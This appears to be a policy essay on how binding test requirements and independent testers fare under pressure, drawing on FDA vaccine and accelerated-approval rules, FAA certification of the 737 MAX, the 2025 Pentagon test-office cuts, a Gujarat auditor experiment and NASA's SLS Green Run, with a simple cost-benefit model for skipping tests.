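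President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, which the standard made practically impossible. In September he said that the White House might not approve stricter rules, and his officials held up the guidance for about two weeks. The FDA then put the same criteria in briefing papers for its outside advisers, who were due to meet in public on 22 October. The White House cleared the guidance the day the FDA released those papers, and Trump called the guidance a "political hit job". Pfizer applied on 20 November, after reaching the two-month median, and the FDA authorised its vaccine on 11 December.

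This requirement had very little legal force, because FDA guidance is not binding and the agency could have departed from it without asking Congress. But it contained a number that anyone could check, and the FDA published it before the main trial results, so nobody could credibly claim that the agency had designed it to help or block a particular vaccine. The FDA had also already told the companies what it expected. Nine drug companies had publicly promised in September not to seek authorisation until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They would have gained little from a lower standard if it made people afraid to take the vaccines.

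### Confirmatory trials that start before approval

The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the strength of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if it later runs a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. Once the drug is on sale, the company usually has less urgency to finish the trial. It may also struggle to recruit patients, because they can get the drug by prescription without the risk of a placebo. In September 2022 the health department's inspectors reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its planned completion date.

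The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. The FDA must set the conditions of the trial by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every six months. If the FDA doesn't require a confirmatory trial, it must publish its reasons. The act also gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

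The main improvement is that the FDA can act while the company still needs its approval. In March 2024 the agency declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said that enrolment in its confirmatory trials was the only obstacle. But under the act the FDA "may" require an early start, so its future leaders could choose to use the power rarely. The term "under way" also needed a definition. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA proposed that a trial should count as under way if enrolment has begun, the completion date is realistic, and there has been enough progress to make that date believable.

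Starting a trial early does not ensure a quick answer. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, began in 2009, two years before the drug's accelerated approval. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, and the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023. A rule about the starting date can't fix these later delays, which the act addresses with progress reports and a faster withdrawal procedure.

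### The cockpit-alerting deadline

The third case is a design requirement that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would enforce when certifying aircraft. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led Congress to overhaul aircraft certification in December 2020. One provision barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner on or after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737's older cockpit did not meet this standard. Boeing expected the FAA to certify two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, before the deadline, but both ran late.

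In July 2022 Boeing's chief executive said it might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not act. Boeing also argued that pilots who moved between MAX models would be safer if every model had the same alerting system. Families of the crash victims opposed an exemption. Four days before the deadline, Congress passed a spending act that exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law. The same act also contained the accelerated approval reform.

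In return, Congress got a requirement that the MAX 10 have an additional means of checking the angle at which its wing meets the air, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must later fit these features to existing MAX aircraft, which helps the whole fleet, whereas the original rule would have improved only new models. The features do not provide the full alerting system that Congress had specified.

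The vaccine guidance held and the aviation rule did not, even though the aviation rule was much stronger on paper. It was a statute with a fixed date, and the FAA had no power to waive it. One reason it failed was that the 2020 law tied the duty to the date of certification, so a two-year delay put aircraft that Congress had expected to be exempt in breach of the rule. Tying the duty to the date of application would have let Congress openly exempt or cover those aircraft from the start, and either choice would have avoided the late contest over a nearly finished aircraft.

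The two rules also differed in how hard they were to comply with. Vaccine companies had to wait some weeks for data that their trials were already collecting. Boeing would have had to redesign a cockpit that airlines had chosen partly because it matched their other 737s. Good wording may not have saved the alerting deadline when compliance was that difficult, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of wording and difficulty. They do suggest that a drafter should ask who will bear the burden when the rule takes effect, and whether they have access to whoever can change it.

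### Do binding tests delay useful products?

Rigid requirements can keep good products from people who need them. The best evidence comes from accelerated approval of cancer drugs. In *JAMA Oncology* in 2018, Julia Beaver and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 25 years of these approvals. Companies had by then confirmed a benefit for 51 of the 93 approved uses, a median of 3.4 years after accelerated approval. If the FDA had required finished confirmatory trials before approving these drugs, many patients would have waited years for drugs that worked. The wait might have been somewhat shorter than 3.4 years, since companies would have had more reason to hurry.

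This is a strong argument against requiring complete evidence in every case. It is weaker against the 2022 reform, which lets the FDA approve a drug once its trial is under way. Even that smaller requirement has a drawback, as the odronextamab decision showed. The visible delay for the vaccines was short. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied 11 days later. Removing the requirement did not bring quick approval for the MAX models. The FAA had certified neither by the end of 2025, partly because Boeing had to fix an engine de-icing system that could overheat.

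Critics have complained for decades that testing slows weapons development. In 1995 a House defence bill would have repealed the laws behind the Pentagon test office, and Roth opposed it in the Congressional Record's *Operational Test and Evaluation*. Two years later, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), the Pentagon proposed changing the office's practices to make weapons faster and cheaper to develop. More recently, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported GAO's finding that testing problems were partly why the Pentagon had not achieved its goal of rapid development. For example, Air Force officials struggled to get timely data on the T-7A training aircraft and to transfer large files. GAO's recommended practices included involving testers earlier. Those delays are real, but removing the requirement to test would not make the data easier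 to obtain.

A fast route can also keep a smaller test and limit how much can be bought after it. In 2014 Congress authorised quicker buying procedures for US Special Operations Command, in a provision reproduced in the U.S. Code. Each urgent item still needs an operational assessment, under expedited procedures set by the director of the Pentagon test office. If the assessment finds a fault, the item can still be deployed, but only if the commander decides that national security justifies accepting the fault. The command may spend at most $50 million a year under these procedures and may buy no more than the low-rate production quantity, which prevents the exception from becoming a way to equip the whole force. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 48 hours of each use.

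## Keeping the tester independent, staffed and paid

Throughout 2025, US law still required a report from the test office before a weapon could enter full production, but the office lost about two thirds of its civilian positions in a month. The statutory text on GovInfo requires that the director have enough professional staff to carry out the office's legal duties, but it sets no number. A secretary of defence can therefore cut staff and argue that those who remain are enough.

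### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*. He argued that these functions slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, about 80% of the office's annual cost. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put that cost at about $377 million.

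Job cuts could provide only a small part of that saving. Even at $250,000 a person, cutting 100 civilian positions would save $25 million. The rest had to come mainly from contracts and the specialist test programmes the office pays for.

The order ended all contractor support within seven days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that analysed test results for the office and stored the Pentagon's raw test data. In early June its president, Norton Schwartz, told employees that the Pentagon had ended all the institute's tasks for the office. The director could ask for more money after 60 days, but by then some of those analysts might have found other work.

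The Pentagon has not shown Congress the analysis behind the order. In August 2025 it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the cuts followed a "comprehensive internal review", but it supplied no study, according to her office's *Sen. Warren, Rep. Norcross Press Pentagon on Refusal to Provide Justification* (2025). A year later Warren and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking who had calculated the $300 million. Congress also told the testing office to report on the reorganisation's effects within 60 days of the 2026 spending act. The office had not done so by May 2026, Military Times reported.

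### Positions and programmes

GAO published the number of authorised civilian positions in each part of the office. The table below groups them.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, land, and space and strategic warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also keeps an oversight list of the programmes whose testing it supervises. The list shrank by 35%, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025.

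The number of programmes per civilian position is a rough measure of workload. Before the order it was 3.0. It would have risen to 8.8 after the first cut if the list had stayed at 265 programmes. With 45 positions and 173 programmes, it is 3.8, or 29% more than before the order. In the four warfare areas, which assess most of the individual weapons, it rose by 45%, from 4.3 to 6.2. Land warfare lost the most, falling from 19 positions to 5.

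These ratios depend on the starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 authorised civilian positions before the order, of which 106 were filled, and Warren's letter cites GAO for the same total. The figure of 126 may include offices that the table leaves out. If it is used as the starting figure, the load per position rose by 83% instead of 29%. Other reports from the time give 94 employees or 118 civilians, so anyone who quotes a percentage cut should say which count it uses.

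The ratio has other weaknesses. It ignores military staff and contractors, and adding even 100 contractors to the 89 civilians would have more than doubled the workforce. It treats a submarine and a radio as equal work. It also improves whenever the office drops a programme, so an office with 45 people supervising one weapon would score very well.

GAO found several reasons why the list shrank, including finished tests, cancelled programmes, mergers, and decisions by the office that a programme no longer needed its oversight. Some of the 92 removals would have happened even with a full staff, but the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years before this drop. In August 2025 the Pentagon sent Warren a "current" list of 251 programmes. Two days later the office posted a new list, dated late July, with 94 fewer. Warren and Norcross said the Pentagon's reply might have been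 "purposely inaccurate".

The office's annual report found that the Army's new infantry rifle, the XM7, with its electronic sight, had a low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The office then dropped operational testing of the rifle from its list and kept only live-fire testing, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The Army can still test the XM7 with soldiers in realistic conditions, but the office no longer plans to check whether that test is good enough. POGO counts 152 programmes still marked for operational testing. GAO's total of 173 may be higher because it includes programmes that, like the XM7, are marked only for live-fire testing.

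### What the remaining staff could do

The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap in expertise. When the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses stopped, they lost access to its test data for about two months, just as they were taking over work from colleagues who had left. The office also lost secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

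The order abolished the senior executive posts held by the office's deputy directors, who had ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Action officers took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. The rank mattered because a deputy has to tell generals when a test plan is inadequate. GAO found that it had helped persuade the services to treat the office as relevant to their decisions. The current director told GAO that he was working to re-create senior supervisory posts, though at a lower grade.

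GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault that the office missed because of the cuts, but this is weak reassurance so soon after the order, since weapons take years to test and field. A smaller office will also write fewer critical reports whether or not the weapons have improved, so a drop in recorded faults would not show that the order was harmless.

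### The case for a smaller office

A former senior defence official told Defense One that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe. The Army, Navy and Air Force run the tests and write the first evaluations, while the Pentagon office checks their plans and writes a second opinion. The official said a change in testing standards would be a more serious concern, and the order did not appear to change them.

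Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown and that reducing it might make some sense. He called the office valuable but "burdensome". Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, opposed the cuts and predicted that it would fail at its mission, but he acknowledged that it did work the law did not specify, such as promoting new testing technology. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

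The official's argument depends on the services continuing to test thoroughly without a strong outside check. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, doubted that they always would. He said the Air Force's own test centre might lack the influence to get a problem fixed, whereas Congress and the press pay attention when the Pentagon office reports one. Warren and Norcross also referred in their 2026 letter to the services reducing their own test capabilities. If those reductions are substantial, the Pentagon office's check is being reduced at a time when it is needed more.

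The defenders have a good case for trimming work that the law does not require, but it only weakly supports a cut this fast and this large. A manager who wanted to remove redundant work could have listed the functions to end, transferred the data and then let the contracts expire. Staffing rose from 30 positions to 45 within months, which suggests that 30 was too few even for the smaller office Hegseth wanted.

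### Does testing cause delay?

A 2011 review gives little support to the assumption behind Hegseth's order, that oversight of testing slows weapons down. Michael Gilmore, then director of the test office, and Pentagon acquisition officials examined 67 major programmes with long delays or serious cost growth. They found that 56 of them, or 84%, had performance problems that came to light in testing. Only eight had delays caused by difficulties in running the tests.

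GAO looked at disputes between the office and the services in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). The services identified significant disputes in 42 of the 454 programmes the office oversaw between 2010 and 2014, or about 9%. GAO studied ten of the 42 in detail and found that the disputes generally added little to cost or schedule.

The two results agree, but the test office helped judge its own effect in the 2011 review, which also looked only at programmes already in trouble. GAO is more independent, but its count of disputes misses the routine work that Kendall may have had in mind. A programme can spend months redrafting a test plan without a formal dispute. These studies did not compare similar programmes with and without the office's oversight, which would be the best way to measure its effect on speed.

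Finding a fault delays a programme in one sense, because the weapon would otherwise have shipped on time with the fault in it. Sometimes a commander may reasonably want a flawed weapon now, and the law already lets the secretary approve full production after an unfavourable report. If the office is cut, the secretary has to decide without that information, and the fault appears later, when the military has bought more weapons and repairs cost more.

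Testing practices can also be slow without being excessive. The December 2025 GAO report urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and made 13 recommendations, based partly on companies that test repeatedly during development. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon and the services had addressed none of them by August 2026.

### What Congress protected, and what disappeared next

Congress responded in the defence act of December 2025. The U.S. Code now requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's duties. Until 30 September 2027, the act also bars the secretary from closing, transferring or weakening seven specialist test capabilities, including those that assess cyber defences, aircraft survivability and the effectiveness of munitions. To waive this protection, the secretary must act through the director, send Congress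 a plan and wait 30 days.

The rule for the seven capabilities is stronger than the budget rule because it specifies what must be kept and gives Congress time to object. "Enough money," like "sufficient professional staff," is a weak requirement because the official who wants the cut can decide what is enough. The budget rule also covers only the request and does not oblige Congress to provide the money.

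On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern has some basis, because many harmless details can reveal something sensitive when combined. But any serious adversary had already had years to download the reports. On 17 August, POGO found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the Pentagon's site, and it posted its own copies. The removal was therefore more likely to hinder journalists, voters and new congressional staff than a foreign intelligence service.

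If the director sends the annual report in classified or restricted form, the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. POGO argues that another law requires the Pentagon to publish such reports, and that removing them appears to break it. Warren and Norcross asked for the reports to be restored and set a 26 August deadline for answers to their questions. At the end of August, Military Times still described the collection as closed to anyone without a Pentagon access card.

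The House's 2027 defence bill includes a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor's listing. Their rank was one of the issues GAO had raised. Congress has yet to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

The Pentagon's testers work for the government, but in many industries the company under test chooses and pays the tester. A laboratory that often fails its clients' smoke alarms may lose business. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this conflict of interest matters in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

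Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an environmental audit each year. The factory hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could order a factory that broke the rules to install equipment or close, so factories had good reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Competition had also pushed many fees below the cost of a proper audit.

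The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly left about half under the usual system. For the others, they changed the auditor's incentives in several ways at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for real measurements.
- Independent engineers measured pollution again at a random sample of factories soon after the audit. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
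- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the back-checks earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%, so auditors had passed about seven of every eight factories that broke the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made a factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

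Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where they had the new incentives. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the change, because the same people behaved differently depending on who had hired them.

The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is small compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations more often than slight ones. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

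The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated factories received them together, but a simple example suggests why they might work better in combination. Suppose a laboratory can keep a $20,000 contract by passing a bad smoke alarm, and inspectors back-check one test in five by repeating it. The laboratory has a financial reason to be honest only if being caught costs it more than $100,000, since 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000. If the regulator assigns laboratories at random, a false pass no longer helps the laboratory win its next contract, so a much smaller penalty is enough. Back-checks remain useful because the maker might still offer a bribe.

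Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. The method transfers best to tests that many laboratories can perform and another engineer can repeat cheaply. It would be harder to use for a fighter aircraft, or for an AI model that only a few evaluators have the skills and access to test, because random assignment makes little difference when only one or two testers are qualified.

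### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

In aviation, the tester can be closer still to the company, because the person checking an aircraft may work for its manufacturer. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. The FAA once appointed individual company engineers, who dealt directly with the agency. Under a later system, which covered Boeing from 2009, the company ran its own certification unit. Boeing chose, paid and managed the unit's members, who judged on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs met FAA rules. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

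The practical case for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, and the FAA doesn't have the staff to examine every part. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's practice, so the estimate may be high, but the cost would still be large.

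The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans (32%) at first to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The FAA can reasonably delegate more once it has reviewed the difficult parts of a design, but it must then hear about any later change that makes a part difficult again.

That did not happen with MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both MAX crashes. Boeing first designed it to push the aircraft's nose down in certain high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes a false reading from that sensor activated it repeatedly. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS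 until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command in a 2012 simulator session. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least one Boeing employee who represented the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the FAA representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

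Delegation was only part of the problem. FAA staff also missed warning signs in work they had not delegated, and Boeing withheld information that any tester would have needed. An FAA engineer reviewing the original description of MCAS would have assessed a much weaker system than the one that flew. Still, the FAA had representatives inside Boeing to learn what outsiders would miss, and the survey suggests that some of these representatives were afraid to speak up.

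The December 2020 certification reform, which also set the cockpit-alerting deadline, still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit and assign FAA safety advisers to the unit's members. Unit members can speak to the FAA directly, and a company supervisor who interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Before the FAA delegates decisions about critical new design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

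The company still pays the unit's members. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. The Gujarat experiment removed this part of the problem by paying auditors from a central fund.

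### Budget, appointment, reporting line and data

A tester's budget is safest when the programme under test can't reduce it and a senior official can't cut it alone. A law could set a minimum tied to workload. One civilian position for every three programmes, roughly the ratio before May 2025, would give the Pentagon office 58 positions for its 173 programmes, compared with the 45 it had in January 2026. This formula would give anyone who wanted a smaller office a reason to shorten the list of programmes, so removing one should require a published explanation. For private testers, companies can pay a standard fee into a fund that the regulator controls, so that no company can reward a particular tester for a favourable result.

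Appointment rules protect a test office's director better than they protect the office itself. The president appoints the Pentagon's test director with the Senate's approval and must tell Congress the reasons for removing one, but Hegseth's order did not require a removal. When the oversight list shrank in August 2025, the nominee, Amy Henninger, was still awaiting Senate confirmation, so the office had no confirmed director to defend it. A rule against major cuts during a vacancy would address this. Where a company needs an outside tester, the regulator can choose one at random from an approved group if enough are qualified. If not, it can appoint one for several products at a time, so that a single unwelcome result doesn't end the tester's work.

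The tester should report to someone who can stop the product and is not responsible for its schedule. The Pentagon's testing director may speak to the secretary of defence without clearance from other officials, and is legally independent of those who buy weapons. This protects the director from a programme manager but gives little protection from a secretary who has made speed the department's main goal. Reports to Congress and the public give the director another way to raise concerns, and create a record that a later secretary can't quietly revise, as long as copies exist outside the department. Inside a company, a tester needs similar access to the board or regulator, and someone other than the product's manager should set the tester's pay.

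Testers need both a legal right to data and a working system for getting it. The Pentagon's director has a right to see all the records needed for the job, yet the office lost access to its test data for two months when a contract stopped. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository, so that access would not depend on a contract. A right to request records would not have solved the FAA's problem with MCAS, because FAA engineers could not ask for a simulator result they did not know existed. Programmes should therefore have to report significant design changes and bad results without being asked, and testers should be able to check some of those reports against the raw data.

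## Deciding a request to skip, shorten or replace a test

Even a tester with a secure budget and full access to data will get requests to drop tests. Some of these requests are worth granting, such as one to reuse old results for a part that nobody has changed. Whoever decides has to compare the time and money the test would take with the losses it might prevent, and a short calculation makes that comparison explicit.

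### What a test is worth

A programme should keep a test if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of running the test + cost of the delay

Here *p* is the chance that the product still has a serious defect when the test begins, *d* is the chance that the test finds it, and *L* is the extra loss if the defect appears after deployment instead of before. The cost of delay includes idle staff, delayed income and, if rivals are close, lost customers.

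In an example with invented numbers, a rocket has a 10% chance of a serious defect (*p* = 0.1), and a full ground test has a 60% chance of finding that defect if it exists (*d* = 0.6). A defect that appears in flight costs $2 billion more than one that appears on the ground, so the test is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $2 billion = $120 million. If the test costs $50 million to run and $60 million in delay, it is worth $10 million more than it costs, and the programme should keep it.

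The test breaks even when *p*, the chance of a defect, is $110 million ÷ (0.6 × $2 billion), or about 9.2%. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether to keep the test because one estimates *p* at 10% and the other at 9%, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

The answer also depends on who does the calculation. Suppose the programme manager bears the test's full $110 million cost in her budget and schedule but only half of any loss, because customers and taxpayers bear the rest. The test is then worth only $60 million to her, so she skips it, even if her estimates are honest. She would have to bear about 92% of the loss for keeping the test to be in her interest. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone who is accountable for both the loss and the launch date.

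Testers can have the opposite bias. A tester who is blamed for every missed defect but faces no consequences for delay has a reason to keep a $110 million test that prevents only $1 million in expected losses. Testers should therefore advise the person who decides, but their objections shouldn't automatically settle the matter.

### Cheaper tests and shorter tests

When a programme proposes a substitute test, only the difference in *d* matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone offers a smaller test of the same rocket for $20 million, including the cost of delay.

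| Option | Chance of finding the defect | Worth | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 0.6 | $120 million | $110 million | $10 million |
| Substitute, as its supporters describe it | 0.2 | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Substitute, if it is half as good as they think | 0.1 | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |

If the supporters are right about the substitute, the programme should take it, even though the full test was worth running when the only alternative was no test. The full test would cost $90 million more than the substitute and add 0.4 to the chance of finding the defect, which is worth $80 million. If the substitute is only half as good as its supporters claim, the full test adds 0.5, worth $100 million, and the programme should keep the full test. The decision therefore depends on whether the substitute would find one defect in five or one in ten,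 which its supporters can usually estimate much less accurately than its price.

For a shorter test, a simple formula gives the chance of finding a defect within *t* days:

*d*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

If a hidden defect is equally likely to be found on each day of testing, the share of defects a test finds depends on its length and on τ (tau), the average number of days it takes to find one. If τ is 60 days, a 5-day test finds 8% of defects, a 30-day test 39%, a 60-day test 63% and a 120-day test 86%. A 60-day test cut to 5 days would miss almost nine tenths of the defects the full test would have found.

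The formula can also be used to decide when to stop testing. With *p* and *L* as before, the first day of testing is worth about $3.3 million and the sixty-first about $1.2 million. At a cost of $1 million a day, testing is worth continuing until about day 72, when it has found 70% of defects. A manager who bears half the loss would stop around day 31, with 40% of defects found.

A programme can estimate τ from the dates on which testers found defects in earlier products. If testers were still finding defects as quickly on the last day as on the first, the test was probably too short. The formula does not work for defects that take a particular length of time to appear. For example, a battery that fails after 90 days of use will pass any 60-day test.

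### Where the calculation misleads

The worst difficulty is that nobody may know *p*. A programme can count past defects in a product with a long record, but a new design has no such record. A programme building its first rocket has no comparable rockets to count either. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below the break-even point of 9.2%, a programme would need 32 comparable rockets in a row without a serious defect.

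Engineers can estimate *p* by analysis instead, but the analysis covers only the failures they have thought of. If they have misunderstood how the product works, their estimate will be lowest where the danger is greatest. In 2019 Bill Gerstenmaier, then head of NASA's human spaceflight programme, made a similar point about a test that analysis suggested NASA could "potentially" skip. In his experience, NASA ran such tests for the "unknown unknowns", according to *Safety Panel Doubles Down on Need for SLS Green Run Test*. The weakness of this argument is that a tester could use it to defend any test. It is strongest for the first run of a complete new system and weak for the twentieth run of an old one.

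*d* can mislead too, because a test prevents a loss only if someone with authority believes the result and acts on it. If a test finds 60% of defects but managers dismiss half of its warnings, its real *d* is 0.3.

*L* may include deaths, which many people would refuse to trade against a launch date at any price. Even when the loss is only money, multiplying it by a small probability hides whether the company could absorb it or the loss would bankrupt it. A company that the loss would bankrupt should pay more for a test than the formula suggests.

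Tests also have effects that the formula leaves out. Engineers learn from a firing that goes well how much margin they have, which helps them with later flights. But a test can also wear out or damage the product, and a false alarm can delay the project by weeks.

### The Green Run

In 2019 NASA considered dropping the main ground test of the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis missions to the Moon. The rocket's core stage is 65 metres tall and holds the fuel tanks, the computers and four engines. In the test, called the Green Run, engineers would install the stage on a stand at the Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, run a series of checks and then fire all four engines for about eight minutes, as long as they burn in a launch. NASA had planned the test since 2011 and, unusually, would run it on the same stage that was going to fly.

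The programme was already years late. In March 2019 Boeing, which builds the stage, told NASA that the first launch would slip from 2020 into 2021. On 26 March Vice President Mike Pence announced a goal of landing astronauts on the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than NASA had planned. The next day NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, told a House subcommittee that skipping the Green Run could bring the first launch forward by six months, SpaceNews reported. He asked whether NASA could remove almost as much risk by testing each engine separately under harsh conditions.

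Separate engine tests would have been a poor substitute. All four engines had already flown on the space shuttle, and engineers had finished testing the engine design for its new role, but the stage around them was new. Sloss explained in *NASA weighing SLS Green Run versus EM-1 schedule risks* that the engines were in effect test equipment for checking the stage. More engine tests would have had a *d* close to zero for faults in the tanks, valves, wiring and software.

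NASA was also considering a short firing on the launch pad in Florida, which would have run the whole stage for only six to ten seconds. The water that protects the pad from heat and noise runs out within seconds, because a rocket is normally gone by then, and Sloss noted that the engines might not have been able to reach full power there. In Spaceflight Now's *NASA opts to go ahead with full-duration SLS core stage test-firing*, Gerstenmaier explained that the engines send some hydrogen and oxygen back to the tanks to keep them at pressure, and that Stennis was the only place where engineers could watch this working as a complete system. Engineers also wanted to see how heat moved through the tanks as they drained, which the Florida firing could not have shown because a tank barely begins to drain in ten seconds.

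Firing on the pad had some precedent. The shuttle programme did it for about 20 seconds with each new orbiter, but only after long firings of a test version at Stennis. Sloss found that earlier programmes had typically done the fuller test first.

The strongest public objection came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. On 25 April its chair, Patricia Sanders, said that no other test would gather the data needed for safe operation. She added that a pad firing could have severe consequences if the stage exceeded its limits, because the pad is less controlled than the test stand. *Safety Panel Emphatically Urges NASA Not to Skip SLS Green Run Test* notes that the panel reports to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator. The panel could only advise, but Bridenstine could not keep its advice private. It repeated that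 advice in June, when Gerstenmaier also said that NASA's internal recommendation was to keep the test.

Members of Congress objected as well. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, where Stennis is, chaired the committee that oversees NASA and asked Bridenstine about the test at a hearing on 17 July. Bridenstine announced on 25 July that the Green Run would go ahead. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Welcomes NASA Green Run Test Announcement*, Wicker said the test would help protect taxpayers' investment and called the decision a vote of confidence in Stennis and its workforce. The Green Run was a sound test, but legislators could just as easily support a useless one for the sake of local jobs, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of a test's value.

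Bridenstine said he kept the test for the astronauts' safety and because it was better to find problems early. It is hard to tell how much the panel, Congress and his own engineers each influenced him. The proposal was also weak because neither substitute could do the test's main job. Workers had already spent more than five years preparing the test stand. NASA couldn't recover that time or money by cancelling, so only the remaining months and costs counted against the test.

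The remaining work took many months longer than expected. NASA had allowed about five months at Stennis after the stage arrived in January 2020. The pandemic closed the centre for two months, and storms closed it for days at a time. In December a practice countdown stopped early because a valve had closed 0.2 seconds late. The valve's helium supply was colder than expected, and engineers adjusted the timing in the software. The fault was small, but it came from parts working together under real conditions, and it might have stopped a countdown in Florida if it hadn't been found at Stennis.

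The engines finally fired on 16 January 2021 and shut down after 67.2 seconds of a planned 485. Before the test, a Boeing manager had said that engineers would have all the data they needed after about 250 seconds. The Space Review's *Green Run, yellow light* (2021) reports that Bridenstine nevertheless suggested that evening that NASA might not need a second firing if the problem was easy to fix, and might still ship the stage to Florida on schedule. The SLS programme manager, John Honeycutt, was more cautious and repeated that NASA wanted at least 250 seconds.

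Bridenstine was in effect raising the possibility of a second waiver, and the case for it was weaker than for the first. A repeat would cost much less than the original campaign because the stage was already on the stand and, unless repairs took longer, needed only three to four weeks of inspections and other work before it could fire again. The engines had not yet throttled down and back up as they do in flight, so much of what the test could reveal was still unknown. Boeing's manager had also stated the 250-second figure in public before the result, which made it harder for NASA to decide that 67 seconds was enough.

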